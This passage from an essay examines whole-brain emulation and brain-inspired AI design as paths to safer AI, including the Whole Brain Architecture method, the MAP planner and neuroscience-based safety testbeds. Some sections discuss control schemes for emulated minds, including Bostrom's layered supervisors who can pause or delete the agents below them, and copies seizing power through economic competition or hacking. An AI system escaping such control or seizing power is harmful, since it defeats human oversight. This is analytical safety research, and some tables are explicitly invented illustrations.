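Drift isn't always bad, since most people approve of at least some of the ways they have changed. When it is bad, a team could restart the emulation from a saved copy, but this would also erase whatever it had learned since the copy was made. An emulated researcher who starts every morning from the same saved state will not drift, but also cannot spend 4,000 years mastering a problem, except by leaving notes for the next copy. Frequent restarts therefore make emulation safer but sacrifice much of the extra thinking time that made it attractive.

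Self-modification makes the problem worse. Drugs can already change people's motives to some extent, and Bostrom expects such changes to be easier to target and study in software. Researchers could correct a fault in an emulation's character this way, but they could also cause one. Experiments on emulated people would also raise serious questions of consent, so careful teams might run fewer of them or wait for permission while less scrupulous teams went ahead.

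It isn't clear that a copied person would be easier to trust than an AI built from scratch. Developers can inspect and redesign an artificial system in ways that nobody could safely try on something as tangled as a brain. But people know the warning signs of human dishonesty and madness, while an artificial system might have goals that nobody thought to look for. The argument that an emulation would inherit human values is most convincing when the emulation is accurate, unmodified and run near human speed for a short time. The argument gets weaker as the emulation is run faster, run for longer or enhanced further, and the plans for rapid safety research and superintelligence rely on these changes.

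### Who controls the copies

Even if an emulation is trustworthy, someone who obtained its file could sell it, run it in secret, or torture it. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* concedes that torture could probably make almost any emulation act against its original, though its author thinks good planning can make this rare. Salamon notes that "Big Brother" could keep restarting people from a saved state to preserve the goals he wanted them to have. She also describes upload clans, groups of copies of one person that might take over through economic competition or hacking.

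Bostrom's most detailed plan for controlling emulations comes close to tyranny. He imagines one police agent for every two workers, one special agent for every two police agents, and so on. The supervisors add at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 times the number of workers, so complete supervision would at most double the cost. Each supervisor can watch, pause, delete or restore the agents below. Bostrom admits that this sounds like a horrible labour camp. He suggests using only volunteers who may withdraw at any time, and storing those who withdraw so that they can be restarted later in better conditions. These protections depend on whoever controls the hardware.

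One answer is to copy many carefully chosen people, so that the decent majority can restrain the rest. This would work if each person had roughly equal power. But if a thousand people have one copy each and one of them secretly makes a million more, that person's copies outnumber everyone else's by about a thousand to one. This approach would therefore also need limits on who may run emulations and how many, and someone to enforce them.

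### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom expects mature de novo AI to be more powerful than emulation, so even if the first emulations went well, the world would still have to get through the arrival of AI sooner or later. Developing emulation first would therefore mean two dangerous transitions, while developing AI first might mean only one, because mature AI would make emulation obsolete for most purposes.

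Emulation could make the second transition, from emulations to new AI, safer. The gap between people and the new AI would be smaller, because many fast emulations would already be at work, and they would have had time to study the control problem. But the emulations could also build AI sooner. If several rival teams had emulations, each might use them to try to win the race.

Let *A* be the chance of catastrophe if AI comes first, *E* the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *B* the chance of catastrophe when AI arrives later, in a world that has survived the arrival of emulations. The total risk with emulation first is E + (1 − E) × B, and that order is safer only if the total is less than *A*. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

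| Invented case | AI first (*A*) | Arrival of emulations (*E*) | AI afterwards (*B*) | Total with emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous, and emulations help | 50% | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| AI is less dangerous, and emulations help | 10% | 10% | 4% | 13.6% |
| AI is very dangerous, and emulations race to build it | 50% | 10% | 55% | 59.5% |

Emulations cut the danger from AI by 60% in both of the first two cases. Putting emulation first nearly halves the total risk in the case where AI is more dangerous but raises it in the other, because the reduction outweighs the 10% risk from emulation only when the danger from AI is large. With these assumptions, the two orders are equally risky when *A* is about 16%. The third case shows that even someone very worried about AI should not want emulation first if it would intensify the race.

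Bostrom sees no clear reason to expect emulations to arrive gradually, as some people hope. *Superintelligence 27* suggests that their arrival might even be more abrupt than that of AI. An emulation may be useless until it is good enough, at which point it could do a person's whole job.

Bostrom concludes that the emulation-first order is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI without it. Deciding to fund emulation takes more than that. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 27*, the case for promoting it is better for people who:

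- worry less about neuromorphic AI as a by-product, about a second transition, and about a world with several competing powers;
- expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The timing condition looks the hardest to meet. Emulation would probably arrive well after AGI, so more funding is unlikely to make it arrive first unless something also delays AI for a long time.

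## The case for using the brain as a design for agents

People who expect emulation to arrive too late can still use the brain as a reference design. They would copy its general layout, including what each part does and how the parts exchange signals, but not the memories and loyalties that a scan would preserve.

The brain is an attractive design for agents because it combines abilities that engineers usually develop separately. It remembers single events, plans ahead, controls a body and keeps learning for decades. It does all this on about 20 watts.

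### A smaller space of designs

Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, argues that the brain can narrow the search for a design. He belongs to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese group that has promoted this approach since 2015. No single theory covers all of intelligence, so he expects AGI to combine many mechanisms. The number of possible combinations is enormous, and the brain is one that works. If a hypothetical agent has ten parts and engineers have five candidate mechanisms for each, they face almost ten million designs. The ten parts also have 90 possible one-way connections between them, each present or absent, so there are about 10²⁷ ways to wire them.

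Yamakawa accepted that computers could search the space automatically, as Clune proposes, but thought this needed more computing power than anyone could obtain at the time. He doesn't simply simulate the brain's physics because, he explains, neuroscientists cannot yet observe a whole brain's activity in enough detail, and even if they could, they would struggle to connect that activity to what the brain is computing.

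The gap in this argument is that evolution adapted the brain's layout to slow, noisy cells that have to fit inside a skull, so the best arrangement of fast digital parts might look quite different. Yamakawa treats a brain-like architecture as a milestone that researchers could agree to aim for, and does not claim that machine intelligence must obey biological limits.

### The Whole Brain Architecture method

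Few people understand neuroscience well and can also write the software, so Yamakawa's group splits the work. Some people turn neuroscience papers into a specification, called a brain reference architecture, and others build software from it.

The designers first draw a graph of the brain's anatomy, called the "brain information flow", in which each node is a circuit and each arrow is a bundle of nerve fibres carrying signals from one circuit to another. A circuit can be as large as the whole visual cortex. The smallest unit is a "uniform circuit", a group of neurons of the same type in the same region. The graph records how many cells each uniform circuit has, which neurotransmitter they use and whether they excite or inhibit other cells. Yamakawa chose this middle level of detail because a diagram of a few large organs has too little detail to reproduce behaviour, while modelling the chemistry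 inside cells makes the design complicated and takes a lot of computing power to run. The graph doesn't assume that the brain is doing any particular task.

The designers then choose a region, decide what it does as a whole and break that function into components. The components and their connections must match the circuits and fibres in the anatomical graph. The result is a "hypothetical component diagram", similar to the diagrams software engineers draw to plan a program. Neuroscientists have worked out the operating principles of only a few regions, so the designers use the anatomy to rule out functional explanations that do not fit it.

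Yamakawa's worked example is the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Many neuroscientists think they implement a kind of reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, called actor-critic learning. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic estimates how good the resulting situation is. After each action, the system calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

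Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's value for the old situation, V(s′) is its value for the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the old situation had a value of 5, the action brought no immediate reward and the new situation has a value of 8, then with γ = 1 the error is +3. The result was better than expected, so the system becomes more likely to choose that action again. In Yamakawa's diagram, one circuit in the striatum, the main input to the basal ganglia, calculates the values of actions, and another in the midbrain calculates the error and broadcasts it as dopamine. Each component corresponds to one uniform circuit, and each signal between components corresponds to a fibre path.

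Next, programmers build the components, often with machine learning. They need little knowledge of neuroscience because they can work from the component diagram. A program built for one diagram tends to handle only the task its designers had in mind, so the group also plans to merge different programs that model the same region. General intelligence would have to come from this merging, since an agent needs to apply what it learns on one task to another.

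Finally, the group checks the result against the brain, because software tends to drift away from the biology as people improve it. Yamakawa distinguishes between checking that the specification agrees with neuroscientists' findings and checking that the software follows the specification. Software could pass both checks and still perform poorly, so developers would also need ordinary tests of ability.

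Researchers have applied the method to several parts of the brain. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021) uses it for the hippocampus and neighbouring areas, which are important for memory and navigation. *Brain-inspired probabilistic generative model for double articulation analysis of spoken language* (2022) uses it to model how people divide speech into sounds and words, and identifies circuits by their labels in a standard brain atlas. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (2021) proposes joining such models into one architecture for robots that learn as children do. These papers show that the specification is usable outside the group's own examples, but not yet that it leads to general intelligence faster than other methods.

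Assigning functions is the weakest step. Yamakawa calls the diagrams hypothetical because they may be wrong, and he allows several for the same circuit. Anatomy can rule out some explanations but may still leave many to search through.

### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain much more coarsely in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a 2022 series of Alignment Forum posts. His "Learning Subsystem" includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up most of the human brain. His "Steering Subsystem" consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

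Byrnes thinks the learning part learns "from scratch", meaning that genes supply its layout and learning rules, but its outputs are at first as useless as those of an untrained neural network. The steering part works from the start because genes specify it in detail. It makes pain unpleasant and sugar pleasant, triggers reflexes, and sends the signals that teach the learning part which outcomes are good.

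Genes cannot refer directly to things like exams or money, yet innate drives can influence plans about them. Byrnes proposes that some of the learning part learns to predict how the steering part will react. When a child tastes cake, the steering part responds to the sugar. Later the sight of a cake is enough to produce the response, and eventually so is the word "birthday". In this way, simple innate reactions can attach to ideas that no ancestor ever had.

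If Byrnes is right, a builder could ignore most of what an adult brain contains. The part that learns might need only a fairly compact algorithm and a lot of experience. But a builder who copied only that part would have an able learner with no goals of its own, and the programmers' reward signal would take the place of the hypothalamus. This is a concrete version of Barrett and Baum's warning about human cognition without human motivations, and it is one reason some researchers want to run safety experiments on such agents.

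The division is a hypothesis, and critics can dispute where it falls. A foal walks within hours of birth, so some of its abilities must be innate. Byrnes can attribute these to the brainstem, but any innate structure that neuroscientists find in the cortex would add to what an engineer has to copy.

### One task, from brain to agent

Suppose someone asks a software agent to order groceries for a dinner for six, for at most $80.

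The cortex stores general knowledge and uses it to predict what will happen. In the agent, a language model does this. It stores facts such as what goes into a curry, and can predict that fresh herbs ordered on Monday will have wilted by Saturday. The front of the cortex also breaks goals into steps, so the agent splits its task into choosing a menu, writing a list and placing an order.

The hippocampus helps people remember particular events. The agent searches its store of past conversations and finds that one of the guests once mentioned a peanut allergy.

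The basal ganglia help choose between actions. In the agent, a routine scores options such as buying a satay sauce, looking for another recipe or asking the user a question, then picks one. If the agent learns from experience, an error signal like δ changes the scores after the dinner goes well or badly.

The hypothalamus helps determine what matters to an animal, for example through hunger and thirst. The agent's counterpart is its reward function or its fixed rules: stay under $80, never buy something that could harm a guest, and ask before paying. These rules exclude the satay sauce, even though it scored well on taste.

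| Brain system | Counterpart in the agent | Where the resemblance ends |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | Language model | The cortex keeps changing as a person works, while a deployed model's weights normally stay fixed. |
| Hippocampus | Searchable store of past events | The hippocampus helps the cortex form lasting memories, while the store only gives the model more text to read. |
| Basal ganglia | Routine that scores and selects actions | Dopamine adjusts an animal's later choices, while many agents' routines never learn from the outcome. |
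| Hypothalamus | Reward function or fixed rules | The hypothalamus keeps a body alive, and an agent has no body to regulate. |

The match is closest for the basal ganglia, because the same equation describes a learning algorithm and, approximately, the activity of dopamine neurons. It is loosest for the hypothalamus. Developers often give an agent its rules as written instructions, which the language model interprets like any other text. In Byrnes's picture, the steering part is separate machinery that rewards or punishes the learner independently of the learner's judgment. An agent whose spending limit is a sentence in its instructions has no such separate part to steer it. A payment system that refuses orders above $80 is a little closer, because it enforces the limit from outside the model.

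### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, describe the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), a brain-inspired agent with detailed test results. They started from the observation that a language model could often recognise an illegal move when asked about it separately, yet would make the same move while carrying out a plan. The model had the necessary abilities but didn't coordinate them.

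MAP divides planning among six modules. Each one is a copy of the same language model with its own instructions and, usually, two or three examples:

- The TaskDecomposer sets a subgoal.
- The Actor proposes two possible actions.
- The Monitor checks them against the rules and sends illegal ones back with an explanation.
- The Predictor works out what situation each legal action would lead to.
- The Evaluator estimates how many steps would remain from there.
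- The Orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached its subgoal or final goal.

The Actor, Monitor, Predictor and Evaluator normally look two moves ahead and choose the action that leads to the best predicted situation. Mondal and colleagues compare the modules to areas in and around the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe most involved in planning. They match the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex, which detects conflicts, and the Predictor and Evaluator to the orbitofrontal cortex. They match the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator to the frontmost part of the prefrontal cortex.

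The researchers tested MAP with GPT-4 on four kinds of problem. In the graph tasks, the model reads which rooms connect to which and has to find a route, sometimes after a door closes or a reward changes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. They disguised it as a puzzle about lists of numbers so that GPT-4 could not rely on descriptions it had seen in training. PlanBench contains delivery problems and a block-stacking puzzle with misleading names. StrategyQA consists of questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop.

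The other methods gave GPT-4 the problem alone, added solved examples, or asked it to reason step by step (chain of thought). Two more methods also called the model repeatedly. In multi-agent debate, several copies with the same role discuss an answer, and in tree of thought, the model explores several lines of reasoning.

| Task | Best other method, % solved | MAP, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Graph: reach the larger reward | 91 | 100 |
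| Graph: four-step route | 50 | 95 |
| Graph: route after a door closes | 69 | 85 |
| Graph: route after rewards change | 54 | 48 |
| Tower of Hanoi, three disks | 46 | 74 |
| Tower of Hanoi, four disks | 5 | 24 |
| PlanBench: deliveries | 17 | 24 |
| PlanBench: disguised blocks | 10.6 | 27.4 |
| StrategyQA | 84.7 | 87.7 |

MAP did best on eight of the nine. It fell behind when rewards changed, but by less than one problem on a test of only 13. On the three-disk puzzle, GPT-4 alone solved 11% and made illegal moves 30% of the time, while MAP made none. The four-disk result is modest evidence of generalisation, because the modules' examples all had three disks.

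MAP solved 74% of three-disk problems. Its score fell to 50% without the TaskDecomposer, 32% without the search through future moves, and 27% without the Monitor. Without the Monitor, 31% of moves were also illegal. Mondal and colleagues gave the simpler methods the same hint about subgoals that the TaskDecomposer received, but the best of them reached only 50%. With a smaller model, Llama3-70B, MAP solved 50% of the three-disk problems, compared with 29% for chain of thought.

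These results are good evidence that dividing up the work helped GPT-4, but weaker evidence for copying the brain. Planning programs have used subgoals and searched through future moves since the 1950s, and Mondal and colleagues acknowledge this history and MAP's close relation to reinforcement learning. They added the Monitor, the most useful module in the removal tests, because language models often break rules. An engineer who knew nothing about the anterior cingulate cortex might have added one for the same reason. They also adjusted the design to each task, leaving out the TaskDecomposer in the graph problems and the search in PlanBench, whereas a brain has to use the same anatomy for every problem.

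The planner is also less efficient than the brain. For a three-disk problem, it called the language model about 43 times and used nearly 50,000 input tokens (words or parts of words). Looking three moves ahead instead of two almost doubled the input but did not help it solve more problems.

A paper on the planner later appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. In a Microsoft talk, *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Easterbrook and Momennejad present the planner as part of a blueprint for future systems with such modules built in. Momennejad hopes it will improve reliability and perhaps safety well beyond what she calls "our toy research tasks". *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats MAP as one example of a general practice in which a designer takes a psychological model or a known algorithm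 and assigns each of its parts to a language model.

Another recent planner, GCML, borrows a different idea from the brain. According to The Brighter Side's *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers*, the system learns a cognitive map, an internal record of how situations relate to one another. It picks a possible next step, partly at random, and uses the map to judge whether that step leads towards the goal. It then repeats this from its new position, so it does not have to work through every option in advance. This addresses the heavy computation that MAP requires, but unlike an exhaustive search, it is not guaranteed to find the best route.

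### Training on recordings of the brain

Engineers could also train an artificial network partly on recordings of brain activity, which would copy what a brain does instead of how its parts connect. The dialogue on davidad's plan raised this as a shortcut to uploading, but it might also improve ordinary AI. Supporters hope the network would learn things that people know but never write down. Artificial networks for vision already respond to images somewhat as the visual cortex does, which makes the idea more plausible.

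This approach avoids the problem that a layout suited to biological neurons may not suit artificial ones, because the network can find its own way to produce similar activity. It also doesn't need a complete scan. But recordings of the living human brain either cover few neurons or blur many together, so they miss most of the activity. Mixing recordings from many people would also produce a system that resembles no one in particular.

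### Flourish and the fly network

Investors have put a large sum behind the idea that neuroscience can improve AI. Former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded the startup Flourish in 2025. According to Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, the company raised $500 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. She cites Wired's report that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos supplied about a fifth of the money.

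Flourish wants to build AI models that use far less power than language models. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain, which would be around 600 watts, and hopes to cut this by more than a factor of ten. The company plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and, according to Wired, to study cortical columns, repeating groups of neurons that may be basic processing units of the cortex. Deutscher writes that the company expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to put a "model that can learn continuously" on consumer devices. Flourish has not publicly demonstrated a working system.

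Wired's report also mentions the efficiency of a network based on a fly's brain but doesn't name a paper. The most likely source is *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025). One of its authors works at the investment firm Catalio, which has also invested in Flourish. The paper's abstract claims that, after little training, the network's accuracy at chess was "nearly 10x better" than that of any transformer, the type of network behind language models, but the paper does not measure energy use.

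Yu and colleagues built a system around the wiring of a fruit fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. They kept the wiring fixed and trained only the parts that fed information in and read answers out. After training on 10,000 games, the system solved about 60% of chess puzzles. After a million games, it solved 63%, and for that result they claim only that it was competitive with much larger transformers.

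It is unclear how much the fly's wiring contributed to the result. A trainable network first processed the chess position as a graph of possible moves, with labels for captures and defended pieces, so the system had a lot of information about chess before the position reached the fly's wiring. Yu and colleagues report no test in which they kept that network and removed or shuffled the fly's wiring. Such controls can change the conclusion. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), an apparent advantage for real wiring almost disappeared when the real and shuffled networks started from the same random settings and the shuffled one kept the number of connections at each neuron.

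A small network also doesn't necessarily use little energy. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model based on the fly's visual system that recognised handwritten digits with 99.34% accuracy. It had about 81,000 adjustable values, compared with 11 million in ResNet18, a standard vision network. Yet the fly-based models needed more arithmetic operations than ResNet18, because signals pass through the same connections repeatedly. Flourish aims to save power, and a fly's wiring could be accurate after little training and have few adjustable values without doing so.

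### General methods and more computing

The history of AI gives a reason to doubt all these projects. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly tried to build their understanding of thought into machines, but that general methods that improve with more computing power have outperformed these attempts. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where the winning methods were large-scale search and learning.

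Modern AI also owes little to accurate neuroscience. Artificial neural networks descend from a simplified model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems connect. Yet networks that descend from it can converse fluently and help solve scientific problems.

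MAP may turn out to be another example of Sutton's pattern. The experiments used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and check their own work before answering, and the MAP paper's comparisons include no such model. If training can produce an internal monitor, a separate one adds less. Mondal and colleagues suggest improving MAP by training smaller models for each role, which would also rely more on learning and less on hand-written instructions.

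Defenders of brain-inspired design can reply that Sutton argues mainly against programming in the contents of thought, such as rules for good chess moves, and that borrowing a general way of learning is different. Sutton helped develop the kind of reinforcement learning that neuroscientists later used to help explain dopamine. This example shows that engineers and evolution can arrive at similar solutions, but it also counts against the defenders, because the engineers had their solution before anyone recognised it in the basal ganglia.

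The reply works better for some proposals than for others. Byrnes's picture fits Sutton's lesson fairly well, since most of the brain's abilities come from a general learning algorithm and only a small part is innate. Yamakawa's method fits it less well, because people must decide what each circuit computes and then build software around their answers. A mistake in the diagram could limit everything the software learns.

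The brain's low energy use gives engineers a reason to keep studying its design, because more computing requires more money and power. But much of the saving may come from the brain's hardware. Neurons work slowly, many are silent at any given moment, and synapses store and process information in the same place. An ordinary chip running a brain-like program has none of these properties. To get near the brain's 20 watts, engineers might have to copy its hardware as well as its architecture, which would probably mean designing new chips.

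## Brain-structured models as safety testbeds

A brain-structured model could be useful as a safety testbed even if it never became very capable. Researchers can restart a model from the same state a thousand times, remove any part they like and record every neuron, which they cannot do with a living brain.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, evaluate eight ways in which neuroscience might make AI safer. They begin from the observation that humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence, and that people usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without disaster and cooperate. The roadmap groups its proposals by the safety problem they address, and some appear under more than one heading:

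| Aim | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Robustness: coping safely with unexpected inputs | Copy how the senses process information; fine-tune AI on brain recordings |
| Specification: getting AI to do what people mean | Fine-tune AI on brain recordings; train it on tasks that follow the course of evolution; work out what the brain's learning signals reward |
| Assurance: checking that AI works as intended | Study AI with neuroscience methods; build better models of human cognition |
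| Simulating the human mind, which might help with all three | Build detailed models from wiring and cell properties; train models of brain and body on recordings and behaviour; build better models of human cognition |

Mineault and colleagues would rather copy particular human strengths, such as reliable perception and the ability to cooperate, than copy people wholesale, because humans also wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation. They also prefer research that improves safety without making AI much more capable.

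Researchers in this programme could use a testbed to check interpretability tools on a network whose wiring they know, to watch drives and learning produce goals in a simple agent, or to study human values in an emulated person. A small network is enough for checking tools, but studying a person's values would require an accurate emulation.

### Checking interpretability tools against a known answer

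Interpretability tools, which are meant to explain what happens inside an AI system, can produce explanations that are convincing but wrong. When nobody understands the system, there is no known answer to check them against. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed how serious this problem is by applying the methods of neuroscience to a computer chip.

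Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, and the resulting simulation was accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They counted a transistor switching on as a spike.

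They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. Each of these helps with some simple operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game needed and another didn't. A researcher who didn't know how chips work might wrongly conclude that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

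Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict later activity in another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

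The most sophisticated method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Several of these matched real signals, including the clock that synchronises the chip's operations and the signal for reading or writing memory. But someone who knew only this would still not understand how the chip carries out an instruction.

Jonas and Kording had complete, noise-free recordings, so collecting more data would not have helped. They concluded that neuroscientists should test their methods on systems they already understand. They acknowledged that a chip is very different from a brain, and that their tests covered only the first moments of three games. If the chip had repeated a single operation, removing transistors might have taught them more.

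The same argument applies to interpretability tools for AI. If a tool fails on a system people understand, they shouldn't trust it on one they don't. Brain-structured models could be a harder test than a chip because they have many cell types, signals that travel in loops, and neuromodulation.

However, *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes from the chip experiment that a complete wiring diagram shows which parts of a system can influence each other, but not what the system computes. Engineers know what the chip's parts do because engineers designed them, but nobody designed the fly's brain. A model built from a fly's connectome could therefore test a tool that looks for connections, but there is no complete account of the model's computations to check the results of a tool meant to identify them.

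An artificial network can provide a better answer. Mineault and colleagues describe how researchers found neurons in an image-recognition network that seemed to detect curves at particular angles. They then wrote the weights for a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and it reproduced the original's main behaviour. This comes close to one of the standards of understanding that Jonas and Kording discuss, which is to describe a part accurately enough for a synthetic component to replace it.

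Supporters of brain-structured models can reply that some of them come with an account of what each part is for. In Yamakawa's method, the designers specify the function of every component before anyone writes the software, so a tool could be scored on whether it recovers the specification. But a component that learns may do its job in a way its designers didn't intend. To check a tool, somebody has to know how the system works, and copying a brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

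### How drives and learning produce goals

Brain structure matters more for studying where goals come from. A language model is trained on text about almost every human goal before it receives any reward, so it is hard to tell which of its aims came from the text and which from the reward. A brain-structured agent could start with a few fixed drives and no knowledge of the world, and researchers could then follow its goals as they formed. Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering parts could serve as a template for such an agent.

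The brain's rewards also differ from those in most machine-learning experiments. Mineault and colleagues point out that the brain generates its rewards internally, from many separate drives, and that these change over a lifetime. Many rewards also fade once a need is met, so water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but much less so after a few glasses.

This last feature might make an agent safer. In a thought experiment by Bostrom, an AI rewarded for making paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. If its reward shrank as it made more, it might stop. But not every human drive weakens this way as it is satisfied. Food never quite loses its appeal, perhaps because the body can store fat, and some neuroscientists speculate that the brain processes money in the same way. A testbed could show which kinds of drive lead to which kinds of goal.

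A young songbird memorises an adult tutor's song and then practises it, with the song as its goal. Some of its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse. The bird's genes cannot specify the tutor's song, so they must supply a way to learn a standard and connect it to reward. Mineault and colleagues suggest that humans may acquire other values similarly, including values from mentors.

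Nobody knows the most important drives well enough to copy them. Neuroscientists understand the reward for food fairly well, but they know much less about affection, parental care and other social rewards. Brain recordings do not settle what these drives are, because very different training goals can fit the same recordings. In one comparison, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. If researchers invented an agent's social drives, experiments on it would mainly test their guess about people.

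Researchers could still use a model based on a wrong guess about human drives to study learning. Any agent that learns from reward might come to value something that merely accompanied the reward during training, and researchers can study that mistake without knowing exactly what makes people kind.

### A test with food and lamps

Suppose researchers want to know whether a brain-like arrangement of drives and learning makes an agent's goals more reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. They put a simple agent in a simulated field, where it has to eat to keep up its energy. A fixed circuit calculates the reward for each meal, which is larger when the agent's energy is lower and zero when it doesn't need the meal. A separate value system starts untrained and learns to predict this reward from what the agent sees.

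During training, all the food lies under red lamps. The agent could learn to value the food, the lamps or both, and its behaviour would look the same in all three cases. The researchers then save the agent and move it to a field where the food and the lamps are in different places.

The main measurement is how often a hungry agent in the new field goes first to a lamp with no food under it. Later choices would be harder to interpret because the agent may have started to learn the new layout. The researchers restart the saved agent in many different fields and repeat the experiment with dozens of agents that began from different random settings. They also count how many lamps without food each agent visits before giving up on them. Before moving the agents, they use an interpretability tool to predict which ones will go to the lamps, so the experiment also tests the tool.

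The researchers need two controls. The first is an agent with the same rewards, training and number of parameters, but without the brain structure, so a single undivided network both evaluates situations and chooses actions. The second is a language-model agent, fine-tuned with the same rewards, that reads a description of the field and chooses where to go.

The percentages in this table are invented. They give the share of first choices that go to an empty lamp:

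| Brain-structured agent | Same agent without the structure | Language-model agent | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | The training probably causes the mistake, because food and lamps always appeared together. Researchers can study the problem without brain structure. |
| 20% | 70% | 70% | The structure helps on this task, so it is worth trying in larger agents. |
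| 70% | 20% | 20% | The structure makes the mistake more likely. This is a warning to people building brain-like agents, but says little about language models. |
| 70% | 70% | 20% | What the language model learned from text probably protects it, so small agents are a poor guide to language models here. |

If the brain-structured agent and its unstructured counterpart differed, the researchers could change one feature at a time to find out why. For example, they could separate the value system but let a single network do the rest of the judging and acting, or give every meal the same reward to see whether appetite mattered.

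None of these results would show that a brain-like agent is safe in general. In every case, the fixed circuit works as its designers intended and never rewards the agent for visiting a lamp. The mistake arises in what the agent learns from the rewards, so correct innate drives would not guarantee good goals.

The number of empty lamps an agent visits also shows how quickly it corrects its mistake. An agent that keeps learning should eventually do so, while a language model with fixed weights can adjust only by using what it has just read. But an agent that keeps learning after training can also unlearn a good goal, so testing it once before release would not be enough.

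### An emulation as a specimen of human values

The case for copying a person first was that an emulation would inherit human values. A more cautious idea is to give the emulation no power and use it to find out what those values are. This could help because people cannot fully explain what they care about, and their actions reflect habits and mistakes as well as aims.

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to solve this problem by working backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. But many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the stairs, for example, may enjoy exercise or be afraid of lifts. Recordings from inside the brain could help decide between such explanations.

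Mineault and colleagues suggest using the brain's error signals for this. The equation for actor-critic learning, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), can be rearranged to give the reward:

r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

Suppose the error is +3, the old situation had a value of 5, the new one has a value of 8, and γ = 1. The reward is then 3 − 8 + 5 = 0. The person was pleased only because their prospects had improved, not because the event itself was rewarding. This calculation is difficult in a living brain because dopamine neurons carry several kinds of signal, and the meaning of those signals changes with the animal's state. Researchers could read every signal in an accurate emulation. They could also restart it from a point before a decision and change one detail, to see whether someone who returned a lost wallet would still return it if nobody could find out.

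Using an emulation only for study avoids some of the problems with putting one in charge. Researchers could run it at normal speed and study any aggression or desire for power it had inherited.

However, a person's brain may reward things the person doesn't value. A smoker's brain rewards cigarettes, but the smoker may wish it didn't. A complete list of someone's reward signals would not show which of them the person endorses. One person also can't represent humanity. Mineault and colleagues describe a proposal that divides human values into those shared with other mammals, those that depend on human cognition, and those that come from social and cultural evolution. A single brain would capture the third group only to the extent that one person has absorbed it.

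Researchers could partly answer this by asking the emulation what it thinks of its own impulses, and by comparing emulations of people from different cultures. The emulation would need plasticity to remember its conclusions between conversations. Researchers would also need evidence that the emulation had preserved the person's values, which are the very thing they are trying to discover. Scanning would probably destroy the original brain, which would prevent them from comparing the emulation with the living person. The best remaining evidence would be records of how the person behaved before the scan.

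This is the most ambitious use of a testbed and probably the last to become possible. Mineault and colleagues cite a workshop that judged emulation potentially the most valuable contribution of neuroscience to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

### A front end copied from the visual cortex

A finding from a brain-structured testbed helps other AI systems only if it also holds in them. Vision researchers have already tried to transfer a safety feature from the brain to ordinary networks.

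Image-recognition networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered, in ways people rarely notice, to make the network misclassify them. To counter this, Dapello and colleagues in 2020 put a model of the primary visual cortex, or V1, in front of several standard networks. V1 is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes.

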